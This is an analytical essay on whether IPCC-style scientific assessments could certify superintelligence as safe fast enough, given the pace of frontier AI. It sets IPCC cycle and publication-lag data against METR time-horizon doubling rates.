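# IPCC assessment timescales and the pace of frontier AI: how fast a safety assessment would have to be

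## The question: can a scientific verdict on AI safety arrive while it is still true?

Superintelligence means AI that would substantially outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies have made it their stated goal, and a large group of scientists and public figures wants governments to forbid it until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Under such a rule, someone would have to establish whether scientists agree. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. A full round of IPCC reports takes six to seven years, and a shorter special report on a single subject takes about two. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, change within months. Anyone setting the timetable for an AI safety assessment therefore has to decide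 how old its evidence can get before the verdict is no longer worth acting on.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for such a prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until most of the public is firmly behind the project (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who come from opposing sides of US politics. In a US poll that FLI released at the same time, 64% of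 respondents wanted no superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the unregulated status quo.

The timetable problem comes from the first condition for lifting the prohibition. The Statement doesn't specify which body would establish the consensus, by what procedure or by when. It also doesn't define who counts as a scientist, how broad "broad" is, or whether the consensus has to cover one particular design or superintelligence in general. Nor does it provide for reinstating the prohibition if the consensus later breaks down.

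The signatories knew that the Statement was not a treaty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called it basically common sense and said it was not a detailed policy proposal, in an exchange collected in the blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the part that matters here, the phrase "until proven safe", because he could not see how existing research would proceed under that condition. He wrote that he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built. Max Tegmark, FLI's president at the time, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

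Tegmark's reply seems fair as a defence of a public statement, but it is less useful for drafting the rule. Child labour laws did eventually need an age limit, but a legislature could set one and leave it unchanged for decades. A finding that superintelligence is safe would depend on evidence about a technology that keeps changing. thezvi, who signed the statement, also doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The finding would then be a judgement that the risk is low enough, which new evidence could overturn.

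FLI has since become more specific about what it wants from governments. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) called for licensing regimes that would force companies to guarantee, before both development and release, that their systems are controllable and safe. Whoever issued such licences would need answers about particular systems, probably much faster than a general scientific consensus could form. Aguirre did not name an assessor or a timetable either.

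### What the IPCC is

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC to give governments regular assessments of climate science. Its members are 195 governments, whose representatives make the major decisions in plenary sessions and elect a Bureau to guide the scientific work. According to the IPCC (2024), hundreds of scientists volunteer as authors for each assessment, hundreds more contribute on specific points, and thousands of outside experts review the drafts.

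These authors review published research and do no new research for the IPCC. They judge how well established each finding is, using a fixed vocabulary for degrees of certainty. One working group covers the physical science of climate change, a second covers its impacts and adaptation to it, and a third covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit it. Each group produces its own report, and a synthesis report combines the three. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, note that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers.

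*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC's working groups meet repeatedly and argue until they agree, rather than vote. Where they can't agree, they report the uncertainty on a standard scale or set out the competing interpretations. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. The process is slow, but a government that has approved every sentence of a summary can't easily disown it at the next climate negotiation.

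### Why people want one for AI

That political weight is much of the attraction. In 2023 Ho and colleagues sketched a Commission on Frontier AI with the IPCC as one of its models, hoping that an agreed account of the risks would make governments more willing to act on them. Suleyman and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) that lawmakers were about to regulate something they did not understand. They liked that the IPCC does no primary research and proposes no policies, because this avoids the conflicts of interest that come with both. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted something similar, according to International Business Times' *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

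*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the United Nations run an IPCC-like process in which officials and scientists write the report together, because the joint work gives the findings legitimacy. Since the paper puts the length of the IPCC process at five to seven years, it also calls for independent scientists to produce a separate annual report on the most advanced systems.

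The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports every year. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) explains that the UN chose this schedule because AI capabilities can shift fundamentally within months.

The earlier proposals give little detail on this point. Suleyman asked for "timely" assessments but gave no reporting interval. Ho and colleagues conceded that the pace of change might call for nimbler, less formal panels than the one they described.

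The IPCC model raises doubts about consensus as well as speed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that experts at a workshop on AI risk modelling saw the model's appeal, but thought that consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates of risk. They expected AI developers to push the same way. Bommasani makes the related point that authors who need to agree tend to settle on quantified expected outcomes, and can leave out extreme possibilities. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks, which would be the main subject of a verdict on superintelligence.

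### From an assessment to a certificate

None of these authors proposed that an IPCC for AI should declare anything safe, and the IPCC itself has never done so. It describes its assessments as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, which means they can set out what would follow from different choices but leave the choice to governments. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) wanted the same restraint for an AI panel, which would avoid acquiring regulatory authority and begin as a pure fact-finding exercise.

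Velasco and colleagues argue that scientific bodies keep their credibility by leaving regulation to others. Their example is the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which has evaluated radiation risks since 1955, while bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings to shape safety standards.

A prohibition with a scientific exit condition would blur that line. Someone would have to issue, in effect, a safety certificate, a formal finding that the scientific condition for lifting the prohibition has been met. Basing such a certificate on the IPCC's model means extrapolating fairly far from what the IPCC does. A four-year-old climate report is still a good guide to climate science, and a minister can read it alongside newer studies. But a certificate has a legal effect, so it has to be right on the day someone relies on it. Companies and governments would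 also have far more reason to fight over its wording than over the wording of a non-binding summary.

### Three durations

How stale such a certificate could become depends on three lengths of time, which are easy to confuse.

- **Cycle length** is the time from the start of one full round of reports to the synthesis report that closes it.
- **Publication lag** is the time from the evidence cut-off, the date after which the authors consider no new studies, to publication.
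- **Age of the evidence** is the publication lag plus the time since publication. It grows every day that a report stays in force, and it is greatest just before the next report appears.

If a report is published six months after its evidence cutoff and replaced every six years, its newest evidence is six months old on the day it comes out. Just before the replacement, governments are relying on evidence that is at least six and a half years old. Over the whole period, the newest evidence is on average three and a half years old. In general, if the publication lag is *L* and the interval between reports is *C*, the age of the newest evidence runs from *L* to *L* + *C*, with an average of *L* + *C*/2.

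| Publication lag | Interval between reports | Age on publication | Average age while in force | Age just before replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 years | 6 months | 3.5 years | 6.5 years |
| None | 6 years | None | 3 years | 6 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years |

The middle row shows an impossible case, a report published on the day of its evidence cut-off. Even that would take only six months off the worst figure, whereas annual replacement takes off five years. So speeding up the editing and the approval session while keeping the six-year interval would help very little. The figures also slightly understate the age of the evidence, because a study that just makes the cut-off describes experiments run some time earlier, often on models that developers have since replaced.

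### Too late, or out of date

Critics of slow assessment usually make one of two complaints, and they often conflate them. One is that the verdict comes too late, after the harm has happened or someone has already made the decision. The other is that the verdict arrives in time but describes an earlier state of the technology.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI effectively, but that the chance to act may have passed by the time the evidence is clear. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, describes how an assessment can also go out of date after it is published. The three help to lead the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by 30 countries, and were explaining why they had issued an early update to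 its January 2025 edition. In the months after governments received that edition, the best score on one very hard set of expert questions rose from about 5% to about 25%.

Both complaints can produce the same number, which may be why people confuse them. In the six-year example, a study that appears the day after the evidence cut-off has to wait six and a half years for the next report. That is the longest wait for a new finding to enter an official verdict, and it equals the greatest age of the evidence. But a report can deserve one complaint without the other. An emergency panel that reports in three months is on time, but its report will be badly out of date two years later if nobody replaces it. A ten-year inquiry might be accurate on the day it appears but too late to help a government that had to decide in year four.

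The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of a rule that could arrive on time and still become outdated. Some current rules assign risk-management duties according to the computing power used to train a model. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power when the models run, so a training threshold may no longer cover the systems it was meant for.

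This is less of a problem in climate science. The atmosphere is much the same physical system at the end of an assessment as at the start, so new studies mostly refine the old findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written when the UN panel was still a draft, contrasted AI with the slower-moving fields that most independent scientific panels cover. AI developers keep replacing the systems under study with new ones. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports the UN panel's warning that preventing a critical incident now does not assure that humans can keep control of more capable systems. A finding of safety could therefore be correct at its evidence cut-off but false about the systems that developers are building when it is published.

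Under a prohibition, a late certificate keeps the ban in place longer than necessary and delays whatever benefits a safe superintelligence would bring, while an out-of-date certificate leads governments to lift the ban based on evidence about different systems. Anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously will fear the second mistake much more. A late certificate is a distant worry for now, because there is nothing yet to certify. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said in July 2026 that science currently cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

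## How long an IPCC assessment takes, and where the time goes

The IPCC publishes dated schedules for its reports, so anyone who wants to copy its model can work out how long each step takes. Peer review and line-by-line approval take up little of the calendar, though people who find the IPCC slow tend to blame them. In the sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, half of the time for one of the main reports had passed before its authors first met.

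### The stages of a working group report

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Under procedures still in force (IPCC 2013), governments, observer organisations and members of the Bureau nominate these experts. The member governments, meeting as the Panel, then decide whether to produce the report and settle its scope, outline, schedule and budget. A second round of nominations produces lists of possible authors. The scientists who lead the working group choose from these lists, aiming for gender balance and a spread of views, regions and previous IPCC experience.

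The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review for at least six weeks and normally eight. Experts and governments then review a second draft at the same time, for at least eight weeks. The Panel can shorten either review period. After another revision, governments receive the final draft and comment in writing on the summary for policymakers. They then approve the summary line by line, but accept the full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through its text.

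The table follows the sixth-assessment report of Working Group II, which covers impacts and adaptation. Most of the dates come from a timeline that the IPCC (2021) revised during the COVID-19 pandemic. The cycle's start date comes from Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff over the next IPCC reports, and the September 2017 date for the approval of the outlines comes from the IPCC.

| Stage | Dates | Duration |
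|---|---|---|
| Start of the cycle to approved outline | October 2015 – September 2017 | 23 months |
| Choosing authors and preparing their first meeting | September 2017 – January 2019 | 16 months |
| Writing the first draft | January – October 2019 | 9 months |
| Expert review | October – December 2019 | 8 weeks |
| Writing the second draft | December 2019 – December 2020 | 12 months (8 planned) |
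| Expert and government review | December 2020 – January 2021 | 8 weeks |
| Writing the final draft | January – October 2021 | 8 months |
| Final government review | October – November 2021 | 8 weeks |
| Preparing for the approval session | November 2021 – February 2022 | 11 weeks |
| Line-by-line approval | February 2022 | 5 days on the schedule |

The three formal reviews lasted 24 weeks in total, about 7% of the six years and four months. Writing took 29 months. The longest stretch was the 39 months before the authors' first meeting.

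The IPCC was also working on other reports during those 39 months. In April 2016 its member governments decided to produce three special reports and a methodology report in the same cycle (IPCC, 2016), and the first special report came out before the Working Group II authors had met. A body with only one report to write wouldn't need three years to convene its authors.

The writing time is harder to cut because much of it is spent on review. According to the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021), the second draft of the Working Group I report, on the physical science, drew 51,387 comments from experts and governments. That is about 220 for each member of the author team. The IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' responses, so an author can't ignore a difficult comment without others being able to see it. The review closed in June 2020, and governments did not receive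 the final draft until May 2021.

The IPCC has one faster product, the technical paper, which goes through two reviews of at least four weeks each and needs no approval session. But a technical paper can only use material that IPCC reports have already assessed, so it doesn't help when the evidence has changed.

### How old the evidence is on the day of publication

The IPCC's fact sheet gives the evidence cut-off for each working group report in the sixth assessment, and Carbon Brief gives the month each report was published.

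| Report | Evidence cut-off | Published | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group I (physical science) | 31 January 2021 | 9 August 2021 | Just over 6 months |
| Working Group II (impacts and adaptation) | 1 September 2021 | February 2022 | Just under 6 months |
| Working Group III (mitigation) | 11 October 2021 | April 2022 | About 6 months |
| Synthesis report | Newest underlying report: 11 October 2021 | March 2023 | About 17 months |

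Government review and approval take up nearly all of the six months. Working Group II's cut-off fell two days before the final draft was due. Staff then spent four weeks compiling the draft, and the rest of the time went to the final government review and to preparing for and holding the approval session. An expert body that published without government approval could probably avoid most of this delay, but it would lose the political weight that approval brings.

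The evidence in the synthesis report is much older. Because the report draws on others that are already finished, its newest evidence was about 17 months old on publication, and its newest physical science was more than two years old. Many policymakers will read no other IPCC report. A safety certificate that waited for a synthesis report would have the same delay.

Even the six-month figure somewhat understates the delay. To count for the Working Group II report, a paper had to be submitted by 1 November 2020 and accepted by a journal by 1 September 2021. A team that finished a study a week after the submission deadline missed the report, which appeared more than 15 months later. Working Group I originally planned a similar gap of nine months between the two deadlines. The IPCC's procedures let authors use some material from outside journals if they can justify it. An AI panel would have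 to use that exception much more, since developers describe many of their newest systems in their own documents rather than in journals.

The evidence keeps ageing after a report is published. Working Group I's next report will appear in spring 2028 at the earliest, when the newest studies in the current one will be more than seven years old. Under the slowest schedule governments are now considering, the next mitigation report will come out in July 2029, when the newest evidence in the current one will be seven years and nine months old. Both figures are higher than the six and a half years in the earlier six-year example.

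### Why the cycles have grown

The first assessment cycle took 21 months, and each cycle since has taken longer than the one before. The dates below come from Carbon Brief. The last column gives the time between synthesis reports, which matters more to readers than the cycle's length because the IPCC used to pause between cycles.

| Cycle | Start | Report timeline agreed | Synthesis report | Length of cycle | Since the previous synthesis |
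|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nov 1988 | Jun 1989 | Aug 1990 | 1 year 9 months | – |
| Second | Feb 1992 | Jun 1993 | Dec 1995 | 3 years 10 months | 5 years 4 months |
| Third | Sep 1997 | Oct 1998 | Sep 2001 | 4 years | 5 years 9 months |
| Fourth | Apr 2002 | Nov 2003 | Nov 2007 | 5 years 7 months | 6 years 2 months |
| Fifth | Apr 2008 | Oct 2009 | Nov 2014 | 6 years 7 months | 7 years |
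| Sixth | Oct 2015 | Sep 2017 | Mar 2023 | 7 years 5 months | 8 years 4 months |
| Seventh | Jul 2023 | Not yet agreed | 2029 (planned) | 5½ to 6½ years | About 6 to 7 years |

The usual figure of "six to seven years" fits the fifth cycle, the plan for the sixth, and perhaps the seventh. The last two synthesis reports came out more than eight years apart.

Part of the growth comes from the amount of work. In the sixth assessment, Working Group I's report alone drew on 14,000 papers, and the first two drafts of all three working group reports attracted about 186,000 review comments. The number of reports has also grown. The sixth cycle had to deliver three special reports and a methodology report as well as the usual three working group reports and a synthesis. Carbon Brief notes that IPCC documents attribute the length of the cycle to this record number of reports and to the pandemic.

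The time the pandemic added is fairly easy to measure for the working groups. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Schedule* (2018) set the evidence cut-off for Working Group I at 30 September 2020, four months before the eventual date. The IPCC (2018) had planned Working Group II's approval session for October 2021, but it took place in February 2022. PAGES, an international network of researchers on past climates, reported that a survey of Working Group II's authors found that competing responsibilities and limited resources had made the original dates unworkable.

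The synthesis report slipped further. Future Earth's *Report on IPCC plenary and the sixth assessment cycle* (2017) listed it for the first half of 2022. In mid-2021, more than a year into the pandemic, the IPCC still expected to approve it in September 2022, but did not do so until March 2023. If the 2017 plan had held, the sixth cycle would have lasted at most six years and eight months, about as long as the fifth. The pandemic helps explain the sixth cycle's record length, but the trend toward longer cycles began long before it.

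### The 1.5°C report, from invitation to approval

The IPCC writes special reports on urgent questions, and the best known is the 2018 report on global warming of 1.5°C. Countries asked for it in December 2015 at the Paris climate conference. The IPCC accepted in April 2016, held a scoping meeting that August and considered the outline in October. *Outline of the Special Report on the impacts of global warming* (Krug, 2016) scheduled the first author meeting for March 2017 and government approval for September 2018. Governments approved the report on 6 October 2018, about a week late.

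The familiar two-year figure for a special report counts only the time from the outline. The 1.5°C report took two and a half years from the IPCC's decision to write it, and two years and ten months from the original invitation. A government that asks for a special report on a new AI risk will probably wait more than two years for it.

The savings came almost entirely from preparation and writing. The IPCC went from decision to outline in six months, while the outlines of the sixth assessment's main reports took 23 months from the start of the cycle. The first author meeting followed the outline by less than five months, compared with 16 for Working Group II. The authors had under five months for the first draft (Working Group II spent nine), three and a half for the second (twelve) and a little over three for the final one (eight).

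The reviews, by contrast, hardly got shorter. Krug's schedule gave each of the three rounds eight weeks, and the second took seven, from 8 January to 25 February 2018, according to the IPCC. Governments then went through the summary line by line for most of a week and through the last night. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) records that more than 500 people from over 130 countries took part in that session.

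Working this fast was hard on the authors. The IPCC (2018) counted 91 authors and 42,001 review comments, 25,476 of them on the second draft. The second draft therefore drew 280 comments per author, more than the Working Group I authors later received. The 1.5°C team had about three months to deal with them, compared with eleven for Working Group I. Volunteers with other jobs might do this once for a report they consider historic, but I don't think an AI panel should count on them doing it every year.

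The pace was also possible because the subject was narrow and the authors could start from the fifth assessment, finished in 2014, and concentrate on research published since. A first special report on AI would have less earlier work to build on. The deadline also helped, because countries had asked for the report to be delivered in 2018 and the IPCC's members accepted that date when they accepted the invitation.

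### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Nobody fixed the dates of the seventh assessment in this way. The cycle began in July 2023, and in January 2024 governments agreed that the synthesis report should appear in 2029. That year they could also have replaced the full report with a set of short special reports, which might have given them fresh findings sooner, but they did not. However, a series of special reports without a recent full assessment to build on would gradually lose the head start that the 1.5°C authors had.

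Governments still haven't agreed when the three working group reports should come out. They failed to agree at sessions in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and, in October 2026, Addis Ababa. In every earlier cycle they had agreed on the timing within two years. The Hangzhou session did produce outlines for the reports, but it closed more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025).

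The argument is mostly about the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of collective progress under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. The second stocktake ends in November 2028 and should guide countries' next climate targets. One camp wants all three reports out by then, while the other wants the impacts and mitigation reports, or at least one of them, to come later.

The case for 2028 is that an assessment is most useful when governments are about to make decisions. Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC scientists took part in the workshops of the first stocktake and could challenge countries' arguments. If the new reports miss the second stocktake, delegates will turn to other sources, such as the UN Environment Programme's annual reports, and Hare fears that less robust science will be used too. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock,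 but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries among those who pushed for 2028.

Even 2028 would be late for the stocktake, which was due to start collecting information in November 2026 and ends its technical phase in June 2028. Under the timetable that the working groups' co-chairs proposed, only the physical science report would arrive before that phase ends. Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate official, expects some countries to object that there is too little time to consider such long reports.

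The argument for a slower schedule is that it would let more researchers and governments contribute. Researchers in poorer countries face more obstacles to publishing in journals, so an early evidence cut-off shuts out more of their work. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, India asked at Hangzhou who would produce the literature for some of the newly agreed chapters. The IPCC had not yet chosen the authors, and the first drafts were due the following year. Governments with few specialists also struggle to review several long drafts at once. Saudi Arabia wanted at least two months between government review periods.

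The IPCC's own procedures give this camp some support, because co-chairs are supposed to avoid or at least minimise overlap between government reviews. The co-chairs answered that the overlaps were intentional and would let experts see two drafts side by side. IPCC chair Jim Skea pointed to a different rule, under which sessions should fit in with related international meetings as far as possible.

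Participation is uneven. In the first review of the 1.5°C report, 77% of the expert reviewers were citizens of developed countries. A few more months might not change this, since researchers in rich countries would also use the extra time to publish. The least developed countries supported 2028, so it is hard to say that poor countries in general want the slower schedule.

Each side has a point about whether the faster timetable is rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis noted that the seventh cycle has fewer special reports to produce than the sixth. Luxembourg argued that the new timetable is not rushed compared with the fifth assessment, which it considered the proper comparison because the pandemic delayed the sixth. But the fifth assessment's mitigation report came six years after its cycle began. The co-chairs' later compromise would deliver the next one five years and two months into the cycle,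 and the slowest option would deliver it at exactly six years.

Some governments and observers think the slower camp is simply obstructing. After the Bangkok session in March 2026, the French government expressed deep concern about "attempts to arbitrarily slow down" the schedule. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia said the countries opposing the timetable were mostly the same countries that had slowed or blocked UN negotiations on cutting emissions.

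The accused countries reject this. India replied that its objections came from "profound concerns" about the participation of scientists in developing countries (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Saudi Arabia countered that the political priorities of a select group were driving the work plan. The IPCC also never agreed to follow the stocktake's schedule. In the sixth cycle, its members considered five-year cycles, ten-year cycles with an update halfway, and seven-year cycles with special reports timed for each stocktake, but the group they set up to choose ended in deadlock.

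Kari de Pryck, who lectures at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction, but that some of the comments on inclusion are legitimate. Her reading seems the most plausible. A government that wants the report to miss the stocktake will make the same request as one that needs more time to review it, so the request alone doesn't reveal the motive.

Skea had warned that delivery by the end of 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026. At Addis Ababa, delegates reduced seven possible timetables to four before they ran out of time, and Skea suspended the session. They also failed to agree a budget for the rest of the cycle, which left the IPCC in what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting called a "serious funding crisis".

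The session resumed online in December and ended early on the 4th with a budget for 2027. Governments again put off the timeline, this time to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that work on all planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called this "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. If Skea's deadline was real, the postponement may already have ruled out 2028 for at least some of the reports.

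All four remaining timetables put the physical science report in April or May 2028 and the mitigation report between September 2028 and July 2029. Governments have argued for almost three years over that ten-month range because the stocktake ends partway through it.

### Time for review and time for bargaining

The 1.5°C report gives a rough measure of how long an assessment takes with the IPCC's safeguards. It went through open nominations, three rounds of review and line-by-line approval, yet took only two years from the outline, or two and a half from the decision to write it. The first assessment was quicker, but it came out well before governments adopted the present procedures in 1999.

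Working Group II took almost four years longer than those two and a half years. The pandemic explains about four months of the difference. Most of the rest seems to have come from a broader subject, longer drafting periods and a queue of other reports, which have little to do with review or bargaining. An AI panel could avoid much of this delay by asking narrower questions and keeping its authors in place between reports.

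Inclusion takes some time, above all to choose authors and give small governments a fair chance to comment, but part of the problem is money. In Krug's budget for the 1.5°C report, about 744,000 of 870,000 Swiss francs paid for travel by participants from developing countries and economies in transition. Paying for research time and for staff to review drafts might help these countries more than moving a deadline by nine months. The same argument will come up in AI, and will probably be stronger there, because few countries have companies that build frontier models or researchers with close access to them.

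Bargaining over the text takes up most of the five to six months between the final draft and publication, but it gives the summary its political weight. Bargaining over the schedule has no comparable benefit. So far it has delayed the seventh assessment little, because the authors have kept drafting, and Skea said before the Addis Ababa session that the science had not been held up. It will start to disrupt the work in 2027, when the rival timetables call for author meetings and reviews on different dates.

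A dispute like this could be much more damaging for an AI assessment with legal consequences. A government that wanted to keep or end a prohibition could get its way by blocking agreement on a date. The safest time to fix the reporting dates is when governments set up the panel, before they know which of them a given deadline would favour.

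## How far frontier AI moves during one assessment

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 the longest horizon of any public model was 27 hours, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the longest horizon would grow about 100-fold during a two-year assessment.

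Critics have disputed nearly every step used to derive that number. Some of their objections are sound and affect how often a panel would need to report, but they don't make a six-year cycle workable.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts.

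Each AI model then attempts every task, usually six times. It nearly always succeeds on the short tasks and rarely on the long ones. METR fits a curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a human time *t*. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when the right-hand side is zero, so its time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

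The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to the time a person would need for a task, and the model usually finishes several times faster. A model with that horizon still can't do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is also closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to an employee who knows the project well. METR explains all this, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people who share the chart online often imply that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

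### The update of November 2026

By early 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. In May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

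*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update of 20 November, added new and harder tasks and gives the 3.6-month doubling time and the 27-hour horizon. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, so the record rose about 27-fold in 20 months. That is one doubling about every four months, close to the published rate even though METR changed the tasks in between.

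The new suite also includes tasks that a program can't score, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the newest models as borderline on evaluation design, while those of a year earlier clearly fell short. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

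Other tests on real work have had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes the kind of work where AI is strongest, and nobody has a comparable figure for judgement.

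The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave a more cautious estimate in July 2026, with a doubling time of four to seven months. Both ends of that range are close to figures in METR's January revision. Measured from 2019, the horizon had doubled every 196 days, or about every six and a half months. Measured from 2023, it had doubled every 131 days, and from 2024, every 89 days. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on the starting date. It also depends on the choice of tasks, since the old task suite gave 165 days instead of 131 for the period from 2023.

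### Growth over the length of an assessment

If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon grows over *t* months by

growth factor = 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *d* is the doubling time in months. With *d* = 3.6, for instance, 24 months contain 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 is roughly 100. The table uses METR's new rate and the slow end of the UN panel's range.

| Elapsed time | What takes that long | Growth at *d* = 3.6 | Growth at *d* = 7 |
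|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | One IPCC review round | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | Evidence cut-off to publication | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | An annual report | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months | A special report, from its outline | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| 78 months | A six-year interval plus the publication lag | 3.3 million-fold | 2,300-fold |

Two years at the fast rate would raise the horizon from 27 hours to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. At the slow rate, it would reach about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. At either rate, a report that described 27-hour systems would be a poor guide to what companies were building.

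The bottom row should not be quoted as a forecast, because at the fast rate it implies a horizon of 90 million hours, or about 45,000 years of one person's work. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split among many people, and it is hard to think of one that would take a person 45,000 years. METR also couldn't time anyone doing such a task.

The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. If *d* were 4 months instead of 3.6, a difference of 12 days, the result would fall from 3.3 million to about 740,000.

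The trend could slow long before then. The post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written after the January revision, attributes the recent speed partly to a shift of computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. It predicts slower growth once that shift ends. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but a curve that will eventually flatten looks exponential early on, so the data can't show when that will happen. The row does show that authors starting a six-year assessment don't know what systems they will be assessing by the end of it.

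### The sixth IPCC cycle, set against AI

It is safer to look back at a finished cycle, so the table lists the main dates of the IPCC's sixth assessment beside AI developments from the same period.

| Date | In the sixth assessment | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | The cycle begins | The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is still 20 months away |
| September 2017 | Governments approve the outlines | Google researchers published the transformer three months earlier |
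| January 2019 | Working Group II's authors first meet | OpenAI announces GPT-2 the following month |
| 2020 | Working Group II writes its second draft | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 in May |
| October 2021 | The last evidence cut-off passes | ChatGPT is more than a year away |
| March 2023 | The synthesis report appears | OpenAI released GPT-4 six days earlier |

If an AI panel had worked to the same calendar, governments would have approved its chapter outline when the transformer was three months old, before anyone had built a GPT model. The chapters would probably have covered game-playing systems, image recognition and self-driving cars. Authors can expand a chapter to cover new developments, but they would have had to fit large language models, the most important development, into an outline that didn't mention them.

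The evidence would have been out of date too. The synthesis report could have drawn on studies of GPT-3, but on nothing about ChatGPT. Ministers would have received it almost four months after ChatGPT's public release and in the week after GPT-4 came out.

That synthesis report is still the IPCC's most recent, and the next is not due until 2029. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about four minutes. The 27-hour time horizon of November 2026 is about 400 times as long, though it was measured on a different set of tasks. That increase took 44 months.

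### How findings about AI go out of date

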